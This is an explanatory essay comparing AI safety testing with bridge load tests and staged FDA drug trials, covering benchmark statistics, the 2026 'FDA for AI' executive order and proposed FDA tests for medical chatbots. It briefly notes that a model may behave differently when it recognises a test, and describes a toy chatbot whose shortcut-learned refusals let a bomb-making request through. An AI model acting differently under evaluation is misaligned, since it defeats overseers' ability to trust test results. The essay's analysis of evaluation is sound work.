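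Bridge traffic has limits, since only so many trucks fit on a span and the law caps their weight. Engineers can also rank trucks on one scale, which let them extrapolate from two weeks of traffic in Ontario to 75 years. A chatbot accepts nearly any text, and prompts have no such scale. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two popular sets of hostile test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Developers can restore some limits by making a product narrower, for instance by having it accept only completed records from one hospital ward.

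A heavier truck strains a bridge more than a lighter one, so a load test with heavy trucks covers light ones too. Language models, however, can solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. This is about as close as anyone has come to a posted weight limit for models. For multiplication, one very small model's horizon moved between 0 and 10 depending on how the prompt asked for the product. A model with 3 billion parameters had a lower average horizon than a related model with 1.5 billion. Larger models may be steadier, but the horizon can't be measured for questions that have no size, such as one about chest pain.

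### Crash tests and talking toys

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that regulators cannot rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, to show that AI is safe, because deep learning has no theory for extending test results to other cases. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds, because less deceleration means less force. Drug trials, they say, similarly use biological theory to choose patients whose results will carry over to others.

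Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a chatbot inside a children's toy. A regulator writes a list of dangerous and harmless requests, and the toy refuses all the dangerous ones and accepts the rest. But every dangerous request on the list contains the word "help", so the model may have learned only to refuse requests with that word. It could then answer "provide instructions for building a bomb". They conclude that every high-risk use needs a human who oversees the system and is responsible for the result, however well the system scores. They propose warning labels for low-risk uses.

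Drugs are an awkward example for them, because researchers have compared similar groups of patients and established that some medicines work, even when they didn't know how. The same approach would help with the toy. If testers scored a random sample of real conversations with children, failures caused by the "help" shortcut would turn up about as often as they do in use. A good sample is enough to estimate an average over familiar situations, though testers would still need a theory to predict behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

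Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that developers keep adjusting their models until the models pass, so a benchmark of realistic conversations stops being a fair test even if its questions are secret. Fresh cases for each test would reduce that problem but take more resources. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy guide, adds that whether a test is valid depends on the claim based on it. The toy's perfect score might support a modest claim about similar requests, but not a claim that the toy is safe.

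### What a clean test record shows

Kaur makes the best case for benchmarks by working out how much a clean result can prove. Suppose a product fails on a fraction p of cases, and testers draw n independent cases at random from its real use. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

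Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

Zero failures on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, therefore bounds the failure rate at about 0.57%. To bound it at the bridge figure of 2.3 in 10,000, testers need 3 / 0.00023, or about 13,000, cases without a failure. If one case fails, they need about 20,600 cases to support the same bound. The table applies the formula to several failure rates; all rows except the one for 2.3 in 10,000 come from Kaur.

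| True failure rate | Clean cases needed for a 95% bound at that rate | Chance that 520 cases show no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59% |
| 2.3 in 10,000 | about 13,000 | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

So small benchmarks are reasonably good at ruling out common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. A company could manage to test 13,000 cases, though that is a lot of work. At five minutes per answer, one doctor would need about 27 forty-hour weeks to score them all.

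Even then, the product would not simply be as safe as a bridge, because the bridge figure covers one member for 75 years, while the test figure covers one answer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. A tool that writes 10,000 discharge summaries a week at 2.3 failures per 10,000 would produce two or three bad ones a week. Most would do far less damage than a collapsing bridge, so a regulator would have to set a separate acceptable rate for each kind of error.

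The rule of three also assumes independent cases, but testers often write many prompts from a few templates. A model that handles one version correctly will probably handle the next, so the second adds little information. Statisticians estimate the loss with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 13,000 cases then provide about as much information as 3,800 independent ones, and the bound rises from 2.3 to nearly 8 in 10,000. Kaur treats this correction as rough, but its direction is right. The stress-testing study collected 9,000 responses per model from 90 prompts, which is useful for measuring how erratic a model is on those prompts but samples only 90 situations.

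Unrepresentative cases are worse, because no formula corrects for them. Thirteen thousand answers without a failure for adults writing in English do not bound the failure rate for children writing in Spanish. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), on software that turns written requirements into engineering models, limits its failure bound to cases drawn from the same mixture as its 604 test cases. All of those eventually passed, which bounds the failure rate at about 0.5%. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case even a test that perfectly copied real use would give misleading results.

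The scoring method matters too. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that their scores depended on the testing procedure and were not fixed properties of a model. Bridge testers have the advantage that they can agree on what counts as a collapse.

### Guarantees proposed in 2026

Levy and Perl want regulators to publish an acceptable failure probability for AI, as AASHTO did for bridges and aviation authorities did for aircraft, and to state the range of inputs it covers. Testers would then sample small variations of typical inputs, estimate how often they change the system's answer, and calculate an upper bound on that rate. The product would pass only if the bound is below the published limit. Anyone could repeat the test without access to the model's internals.

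Separating the value judgement from the measurement improves on rules that ask for "acceptable" risk without a number. The measurement is less convincing, because it starts from inputs that the system already gets right and so tests steadiness more than accuracy. It also assumes that confidence scores follow a normal distribution, and Levy and Perl report that the scores of language models often don't when the inputs contain typing errors. Their example, an automatic braking system, borrows aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. A margin of error that small, at 99% confidence, would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples by the formula they use. They describe the example as a proof of concept and leave certification of a real system to future work.

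*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) suggests applying explicit safety multipliers when extrapolating from a benchmark to real use, much like load factors. A company that measured one failure in 1,000 might have to plan for five in 1,000. But AASHTO could justify its load factor of 1.75 for traffic because researchers had weighed trucks and compared the results with a target. Deriving a multiplier for a medical chatbot would require measuring how far its failure rate in use exceeds its failure rate in tests.

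Makers might also hope to reach a low error rate by stacking safeguards. If a model errs once in 100 cases and a filter misses one error in 100, the combined rate is as low as 1 in 10,000 only if the filter is at least as good at catching the model's errors as at catching others. A filter built on the same model may well share its blind spots. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a formal result that, when failures may depend on one another in any way, separate tests of the layers prove no more than testing the whole system would. Neighbouring girders give a bridge better backup because engineers can calculate how load moves between them.

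Kaur thinks judgments about rare and serious failures have to rest on evidence other than benchmarks. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly calls for safety cases about the deployed system to replace or extend benchmark-only evaluation. In a hospital, such a case might combine 13,000 sampled summaries with ordinary software that blocks any dose above a set maximum. Engineers can test that rule at its limit and reason about every larger dose, much as they do with weight on a bridge. The rule would not catch a dose below the maximum that is wrong for the patient, so for those errors the hospital would still depend on the sample and on whoever reads the summary.

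## Drug approval: staged trials and the cost of waiting for them

Unlike a bridge designer, who can calculate whether a beam will hold, a drug company can't calculate whether a new medicine will work. It has to give the medicine to people and record what happens, starting with a few dozen and then thousands only if the early results look acceptable. Trials can test a product even when nobody knows how it works, which makes them attractive for language models. But they are slow, and patients who would benefit from a medicine have to wait for it.

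### From the laboratory to a decision

Researchers first study the drug's chemistry and test it in cell cultures and animals, a stage that takes 2 to 6.5 years according to Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*. The company then files an Investigational New Drug application, which contains the animal results, manufacturing details, plans for human studies and any earlier human data. The FDA has 30 days to review it. The agency can impose a clinical hold if, for example, volunteers would face unreasonable risk or the investigators are unqualified, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research. Holds are rare, and more often the agency sends comments meant to improve the trial.

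The numbers of people and the lengths of the three phases in the table come from the FDA's guide. The failure rates come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a white paper from Citeline, which sells data on drug development. These rates cover 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, each for one drug and one disease.

| Stage | What it asks | People | Length | Programmes that stop here |
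|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | How much can the body tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? | 20–100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | 53% |
| Phase 2 | Are there signs that it works in patients, and what side effects appear? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 72% |
| Phase 3 | Does it benefit a specific group of patients, and does it cause rarer or slower harms? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 45% |
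| Application and review | Does the evidence justify selling it for this use, with this label? | No new patients | Usual target of 6 or 10 months | 8% |

Multiplying the four pass rates gives 6.7%, so about one in fifteen programmes that enter phase 1 ends in approval. Programmes do not always stop because the drug failed. Chancellor names poor market prospects as a leading reason for stopping, and companies also now abandon programmes sooner. In 2006–08 more than 75% of programmes passed phase 1, which was then mainly a safety test. By 2021–23 fewer than 40% did, as companies increasingly enrolled patients in phase 1 and looked for early signs that the drug worked.

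After phase 3 the company submits a very large dossier with its trial results, manufacturing data and proposed label. FDA doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists review it, and their analysis sometimes contradicts the company's, according to the AI Now Institute. The agency then either approves the drug or tells the company what is missing, and the company can run another trial and reapply. The review is more than a formality even though only 8% of programmes stop at this point, because companies know roughly what the FDA will accept and have usually dropped the weak drugs already.

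### Randomisation, blinding and outcomes named in advance

If doctors choose which patients get a new heart drug and those patients live longer than the others, the drug may have helped, or the doctors may have picked healthier people. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug and who gets the comparison treatment. Apart from the treatment, the two groups then differ only by luck, whether in age, illness, income or things nobody thought to measure. Statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck would plausibly produce.

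Patients who know they are taking a new drug may report feeling better, and doctors who know it may interpret an unclear scan more favorably. Blinding keeps patients, doctors, or both from knowing who is getting the drug, often by using a placebo, an inactive treatment that looks like the drug.

Researchers also name the main outcome before they see any results, because a company that could choose it afterwards could usually report a success, even for a useless drug. If researchers tested such a drug on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, they would have a 64% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

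None of this makes up for a poor comparison in a trial. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, acknowledge that critics have faulted the FDA for letting companies test new drugs against treatments that American patients no longer use. Makary wrote the article as FDA commissioner and Prasad as head of its centre for biologics. An AI product could gain a similar unfair advantage if its maker compared it with a doctor who had no reference books.

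### Proxy outcomes

Waiting for deaths or strokes can take years, so researchers often use a proxy, which is quicker to measure and which they expect to track what patients care about. Blood pressure, for example, is a proxy for the risk of stroke. Some proxies work very well. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts, and Prasad and Makary point out that national cancer statistics show the later fall in deaths.

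The heart drugs encainide and flecainide improved a proxy for survival but increased deaths. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and both drugs suppress those beats, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed them to heart-attack survivors. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which the US government funded, tested whether the drugs helped patients live longer. Researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats largely disappeared. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug that had suppressed their extra beats or to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

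A language model's score on medical exam questions is also a proxy for whether its advice helps patients. A pupil's success on practice problems with an AI tutor is likewise a proxy if the school wants to know what the pupil can do without the tutor.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether an AI tool that checks prescriptions cuts the share of patients who suffer a serious error from 5% to 3%. The researchers have to settle two things first. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance they will accept of finding a difference when none exists. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For n patients in each arm, a standard approximation is:

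n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.05 − 0.03)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle bracket adds the variances of a yes-or-no outcome in the two arms. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.0766 / 0.0004, or about 1,500 patients per arm. The researchers would expect about 75 patients with serious errors in one arm and 45 in the other.

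Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting small improvements takes large trials. A fall from 5% to 4% would take about 6,700 patients per arm to detect, and a fall from 0.5% to 0.3% about 15,600. A trial also needs more patients if it assigns whole wards instead of individual patients, because patients on one ward share doctors and habits. With 25 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, as it was for groups of similar test prompts, so the original 1,500 patients become 5,100.

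A 5% significance level allows for chance results in both directions, so a useless drug has a 2.5% chance (250 in 10,000) of looking beneficial in one trial. FDA officials Prasad and Makary put the chance of this happening in two trials at 6 in 10,000. The FDA traditionally relied on two trials, but in February 2026 the two officials announced that one would be the default, together with confirmatory evidence such as a well-understood mechanism or results from similar drugs. They estimate that a single pivotal trial, the kind that decides an approval, costs $30 million to $150 million. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) found that one had already been the most common number of studies behind a new approval since 2017.

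The value of a second trial depends on how many of the drugs that companies test are useless. If only 50 of 1,000 drugs worked, one trial of each with 80% power would pass 40 good drugs and about 24 useless ones, so more than a third of the approvals would be mistakes. Requiring two successes would leave about one useless drug, but only 32 good ones. If 500 of the 1,000 worked, a single trial would pass 400 good drugs and about 12 useless ones, so a second would add much less.

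Prasad and Makary think modern drug development is closer to the 500, because companies now understand the biology before they start. Former senior FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the single-trial policy, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports a concern that one trial, even a large one, may not reveal all of a drug's benefits and risks in a disease as common as diabetes.

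As an exception to the policy, the FDA may still ask for more trials when a treatment's mechanism is "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific". Those words fairly describe a language model, so an AI product under the same policy seems a natural candidate for two trials.

### Trials without a theory

Randomisation, a comparison group, an outcome named in advance and the sample-size formula all work without anyone having to explain how the product has its effect. Engineers can't predict how a model will answer a prompt they haven't run, but researchers can still count serious errors among 1,500 patients whose doctors used it and 1,500 whose doctors didn't. Researchers have already run randomised trials of language models in medicine and teaching. Doctors and pupils will usually know whether they have the tool, but the people who assess the patients' records or mark the pupils' scripts don't have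 to know.

Other parts of drug development do depend on theory. Researchers use animal data to choose the first human doses. Chatbots have no equivalent of animal testing, though simulated patients may partly fill that role. Doctors also use biology to extend a result to people outside the trial. For example, they reduce the doses of many drugs for patients with failing kidneys, which clear those drugs more slowly. If an AI tutor raises algebra scores among fourteen-year-olds, a school has no comparable way to predict its effect on eleven-year-olds, and may need another trial.

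A phase 3 trial takes one to four years, while AI models are often replaced after 10 to 15 months, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in Out of Control, a newsletter that opposes AI licensing. By the end of a three-year trial, the model tested might be two or three versions out of date.

Not every trial has to be that long, because the length depends on how fast people enrol and how long the outcome takes to appear. A hospital group with 1,000 suitable patients a week could enrol 3,000 for the prescription trial in three weeks, and would learn of many errors within days. A trial that judges a tutor by end-of-year exams takes a school year however many pupils join. The supplier in either trial would have to keep the tested version unchanged until the end, which is easier to promise for three weeks than for a school year.

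### Approving a bad product or holding back a good one

A regulator can approve a product that turns out to be harmful or useless, or hold back one that would have helped. Demanding more evidence reduces the risk of a bad approval but delays good drugs. Officials face worse consequences for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one. A patient injured by an approved drug can go to the newspapers, but the family of someone who died waiting may never learn that the drug existed. Out of Control calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard" and argues that the FDA is too cautious because they go uncounted.

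A made-up example shows what the trade-off depends on. Suppose a drug would stay on sale for ten years, and would save 2,000 lives a year if it works or kill 500 people a year if it is harmful. A one-year trial would determine which is true. Let p be the probability that the drug works.

- With the trial, the expected saving is 18,000p lives, because a good drug loses one year and a harmful one never goes on sale.
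- If the drug goes on sale at once and nobody ever notices the harm, the expected saving is 20,000p − 5,000(1 − p).
- If it goes on sale at once and doctors notice the harm within a year, the expected saving is 20,000p − 500(1 − p).

If nobody would notice the harm, the trial is worth waiting for unless p is above about 71%. If doctors would notice it within a year, that threshold falls to 20%. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on how well people can spot harm after release, and they often can't. Heart-attack survivors often die of heart trouble anyway, so doctors in ordinary practice had little reason to suspect encainide or flecainide.

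The best-known evidence of harm from slow drug approval, which critics call "drug lag," concerns beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. The newsletter Out of Control reports that Europeans could get the beta-blocker propranolol three years before the FDA first allowed it in 1968, and that American approval for high blood pressure and angina took another ten years. It cites expert estimates that beta-blocker delays led to thousands of deaths a year, and broader estimates that FDA delays lead to tens of thousands of deaths per decade.

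Estimates of deaths from drug lag multiply the number of patients who could have taken a drug by the share it would have saved. For heart-attack survivors, the evidence on that share came from randomised trials. In the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, 7.2% of patients on propranolol died over about two years, against 9.8% on placebo, but the results appeared only in the early 1980s, so an official deciding in 1970 had much less evidence. Early access also harmed some European patients. Practolol, another beta-blocker, damaged their eyes and abdominal linings before its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. The FDA never approved it. Drug lag probably caused deaths, but a fair count would subtract the injuries that waiting prevented.

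Delay is hardest to defend when patients are dying and have nothing else to take. Out of Control gives the example of a 1988 demonstration at the FDA's headquarters, where over a thousand AIDS patients and campaigners demanded experimental drugs.

Thalidomide is the obvious case of harm prevented. The AI Now Institute quotes a legal scholar's view that the FDA's refusal to approve it shaped how the public saw the agency and helped justify its wider powers. One famous refusal doesn't show how much harm approval prevents in an ordinary year, but phase 3 failures give some idea. About 45% of programmes stop at that stage, although each drug had looked good enough in phase 2 for its company to pay for a much larger trial. Without an approval rule, companies could have sold some of those drugs on the phase 2 results. Nobody knows how many would have hurt people and how many would only have wasted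 their money, so some of the harm that approval prevents is invisible too.

Approval also produces knowledge, because companies test more when a regulator can turn them down. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a company that depends on new drugs has good reason to behave well, since it will soon need the same regulator's approval again. Carpenter takes no position on whether the benefits of approval outweigh its drawbacks in medicine. That depends partly on how useful trial results are to people outside the company. A trial that shows a drug doesn't work can help rival companies, doctors and patients, but none of them pay for it, so a company has little reason of its own to run it.

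The AI Now Institute credits the FDA with building a field of expertise in this way. Since 2007 the law has also required the agency to share the analysis behind its approvals, and companies to publish some of their data. But Kaplan found that results took longer on average to become public than the one-year legal limit. The approval process also missed the dangers of encainide and flecainide, which a government-funded trial exposed when the drugs were already on sale.

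### The "FDA for AI" dispute of 2026

The Trump administration had mostly tried to keep AI regulation to a minimum. Then in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit software flaws, an ability that alarmed officials. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an executive order on such models. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies would release them "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

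The remark drew strong reactions from people who had thought the idea was dead. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded by pledging to empower innovators, "not bureaucracy", which Out of Control took as a retreat. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed the signing. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, mentions reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other technology leaders had telephoned Trump before the postponement.

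The May draft gave the government up to 90 days to review an advanced model, and the final order cut this to 30, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The Next Web describes the 90-day review as mandatory, but NHPR does not mention this.

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, officials develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The order bars the use of these provisions to create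 any mandatory licence or permit. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that wider release usually follows release to the partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

Unlike drug approval, the order doesn't oblige a company to submit a model, and it gives officials no formal power to refuse one. The FDA takes the same 30 days just to decide whether a company may begin testing a drug on people. The benchmark covers only cyberattacks, so a model could raise no concerns at the NSA and still give dangerous advice about insulin. In early July, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, said the administration would not require formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026).

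By then, some critics thought the government had created a licensing system anyway. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that after Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found the rule so hard to enforce that it shut the models down, and Fable returned weeks later with tighter limits. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

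Londoño dislikes FDA-style approval but considers this arrangement worse in some ways. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and a system set up by Congress would come with public reasons and a chance to appeal, neither of which the AI companies got. Drug companies can at least look up what the FDA requires. The administration finished its voluntary AI framework in August but still had not released it publicly in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read it but open-source developers mostly had not seen a preview.

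Out of Control argues more broadly against any pre-approval of models. A late drug hurts the patients who need it, but a late model could hold back the whole economy, because one model may help to read scans, detect fraud, translate records and find security flaws. Large companies have the money for lawyers and long waits, but start-ups and university laboratories don't. The newsletter also argues that AI systems produce speech, so making them wait for approval may be an unconstitutional prior restraint.

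The economic argument against requiring approval is strong for models but much weaker for products with particular uses. If a regulator held back a tool that sets insulin doses, a bank could still use the underlying model to detect fraud. How much people lose by waiting also depends on what they have in the meantime. A hospital that waits for a better model usually still has the previous one, so it loses only the improvement. Someone with no doctor or other source of advice loses more.

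### Narrower scope, staged release and conditional approval

Requiring approval only for the riskiest products would reduce the harm caused by delay. Londoño wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported in August that the White House planned to exempt some lower-cost open models, which other people can download and run, from its voluntary scheme. Price is a poor guide to risk in medicine, though, because a cheap model that advises on chest pain can miss a heart attack just as an expensive one can. Sorting products by use and by the harm from a wrong answer, as the FDA's grid does, would exempt more of the economy and still cover the insulin tool.

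The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the government's narrow scheme but adding outside assessors, because the NSA director now both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It also proposes publishing criteria for trusted partners. Outside assessment would take extra time, but the federation considers the delay manageable because the research centres it has in mind already do similar work for the government.

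Staged release gives some people access sooner while the rest wait. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it first gave to a select group of technology companies. Drug trials are similar, since a phase 3 volunteer may get the drug years before the public does. A hospital group could introduce an AI tool on five wards, then on fifty, and draw lots to decide which wards go first. The wards still waiting would be the comparison group, so the rollout would also be a randomised trial.

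Small early stages reveal only common harms. By the rule of three, if none of 300 patients has a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. If none of 3,000 does, it could be as high as about 0.1%. The first users may also be unrepresentative. For example, a month of use by security engineers won't show what happens when a frightened parent uses the model at night.

Conditional approval lets a company sell a product before the evidence is complete, but requires it to supply the rest later. The FDA introduced the American version, called accelerated approval, in 1992, after the AIDS protests. For serious diseases without good treatments, the agency can approve a drug based on its effect on a proxy that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails. This worked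 well for imatinib but badly for Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved Makena in 2011, and the confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

Carpenter suggests that regulators may find it easier to reverse their decisions in AI than in other fields, and so could learn from trying out parts of an approval system. That seems right for a chatbot that runs on its maker's computers, because the company can quickly switch it off. Massengill's elixir was harder to withdraw because it had to be tracked down bottle by bottle. An open model is more like the elixir, since nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

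Even a hosted product can become hard to remove once a hospital has cut the staff who used to do the work, or a school has rebuilt its lessons around a tutor. A regulator could set the approval to expire on a fixed date unless the company delivers its trial, so that a delay would hurt the company rather than the patients. By that date, however, the hospital might depend on the product enough to ask for an extension itself.

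## Testing language models for medical use

The maker of a medical chatbot can ask it thousands of questions before any patient uses it, but a drug company can't test a pill this way. Most of the published evidence on medical language models comes from such tests. The simplest use exam questions, and more elaborate ones simulate a consultation. In a more realistic test, the product runs during real care without affecting treatment. The most realistic tests are trials with patients. Relatively few studies reach that stage, and high scores on less realistic tests have sometimes been poor predictors of results in more realistic ones.

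### How the FDA would examine a product

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 arranges these tests into what it calls a competency-based approach. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the agency describes it as "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". Examiners test a sample of a medical student's knowledge rather than examining her on every patient she might meet, and then senior doctors watch her work.

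Testers can't try every possible question on a chatbot either. As Eglovitch reports, the paper cites two studies that call generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules.

The approach has two parts. Device benchmarking tests the finished product on prepared questions and cases, without patients. Clinical confirmation then checks whether the product works in realistic conditions. Crowell & Moring compares these to a doctor's board exams and supervised practice. The FDA suggests ten elements for benchmarking, in four groups, and Innolitics describes them in detail.

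| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How soon it tells the user to get help; false reassurance and false alarms |
| Safety | Staying within its purpose | Whether hostile prompts, emotional pressure or a long chat draw it off course; needless refusals also count as failures |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
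| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible readings |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clear language, empathy, wording that invites too much trust |
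| Generalisability | Consistency | Similar answers on repeated runs and after rewording |
| Generalisability | Different groups of users | Performance across dialects, accents, literacy levels and demographic groups |
| Agentic | Acting in several steps | Noticing when a tool has failed; asking a person before doing anything irreversible |

The last group applies only to agentic products, which plan and carry out a series of actions themselves. Makers would choose the elements that fit their product's intended use and risk, so a tool that only summarises records wouldn't need to show empathy.

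Makers would also set their methods and pass marks before testing. They would base the scoring rules on clinical guidelines or have experts validate them. Assessors, including any language models used as assessors, would have to be independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer.

Setting the pass mark is harder. Lenz objects that the FDA doesn't explain how a maker should set one for a product whose answers vary, and thinks the agency should have addressed this before discussing test methods. For open-ended answers, the FDA suggests comparison with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a product passes. If the panel recognises 98 of 100 emergencies and the median clinician recognises 90, a chatbot that recognises 93 would pass only if compared with the median clinician.

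### From old records to a randomised trial

The FDA lists five methods of clinical confirmation, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The last column of the table contains general reasoning about study design.

| Method | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The product works through information from past patients | Facts that nobody recorded at the time |
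| Shadow deployment | The product runs on live cases, but its output stays hidden from the people giving care | How staff or patients would react to the output |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors consult the product | The confusion and fear of people who are really ill |
| Clinician adjudication | Doctors judge the product's output on real cases, sometimes without knowing its source | Whether anyone would have acted on it |
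| Prospective study | Researchers enrol patients and follow what happens, at best with random assignment | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

The steps can overlap. For example, a hospital could run a product in shadow mode for a month and have doctors adjudicate the results. The FDA also accepts that some products might need no prospective study. Lenz considers the methods reasonable and notes that other kinds of device already use them, but it is still unclear how many cases each method needs.

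Shadow deployment is probably the biggest practical advantage that software has over drugs. A hospital can record what a triage tool would have advised for 10,000 patients without exposing any of them to its mistakes. But the hospital would need a rule for when to show staff the hidden advice. If the tool correctly warns of a heart attack that the doctor has missed, somebody ought to see the warning before the study ends.

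### Exam questions, and what replaced them

Early tests used questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.6% on one such set, MedQA, in late 2022, and Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% a few months later. Later models passed 95%. Once most models score near the maximum, a benchmark is saturated, and the remaining differences in score may come from luck or badly written questions.

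Old exam questions also circulate on the internet, where developers collect training text, so a model may have seen the answers. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that models were relying on familiar patterns by replacing the correct option in 68 questions with "none of the other answers", which then became the right choice. A doctor who knew the medicine should still have been able to answer. The six models' accuracy fell by between about 9 and 38 percentage points. The change makes the questions somewhat harder for anyone, so memory doesn't explain the whole drop, but the original scores clearly overstated what some of the models could do.

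OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses conversations instead of multiple-choice questions. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional. A language model wrote most of the conversations from situations the physicians had listed. The physicians then wrote a separate scoring guide for each conversation.

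Under a scoring guide, an answer might gain points for telling the user to call an ambulance and for asking how long the pain has lasted, and lose points for recommending a dangerous drug. Its score is the share of available points it earns, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of answers were safe. A long answer can earn points for completeness and still omit the most important advice.

A subset of HealthBench called Consensus addresses this problem. It has 3,671 conversations and uses 34 standard criteria for critical behaviour, such as referring emergencies. Several physicians validated these criteria. OpenAI also measured both the average score and the worst score across sixteen answers to the same question. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, reports that the worst-case score was about a third lower than the average, and that the models were still unreliable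 at recognising emergencies and asking for missing information. Models have improved since then, but worst-case scores still matter because a patient with chest pain gets only one answer, which may be worse than the average.

OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers, and its best models scored higher than the physicians did. The physicians could improve on answers they were given from September 2024 models, but not on those from the April 2025 models.

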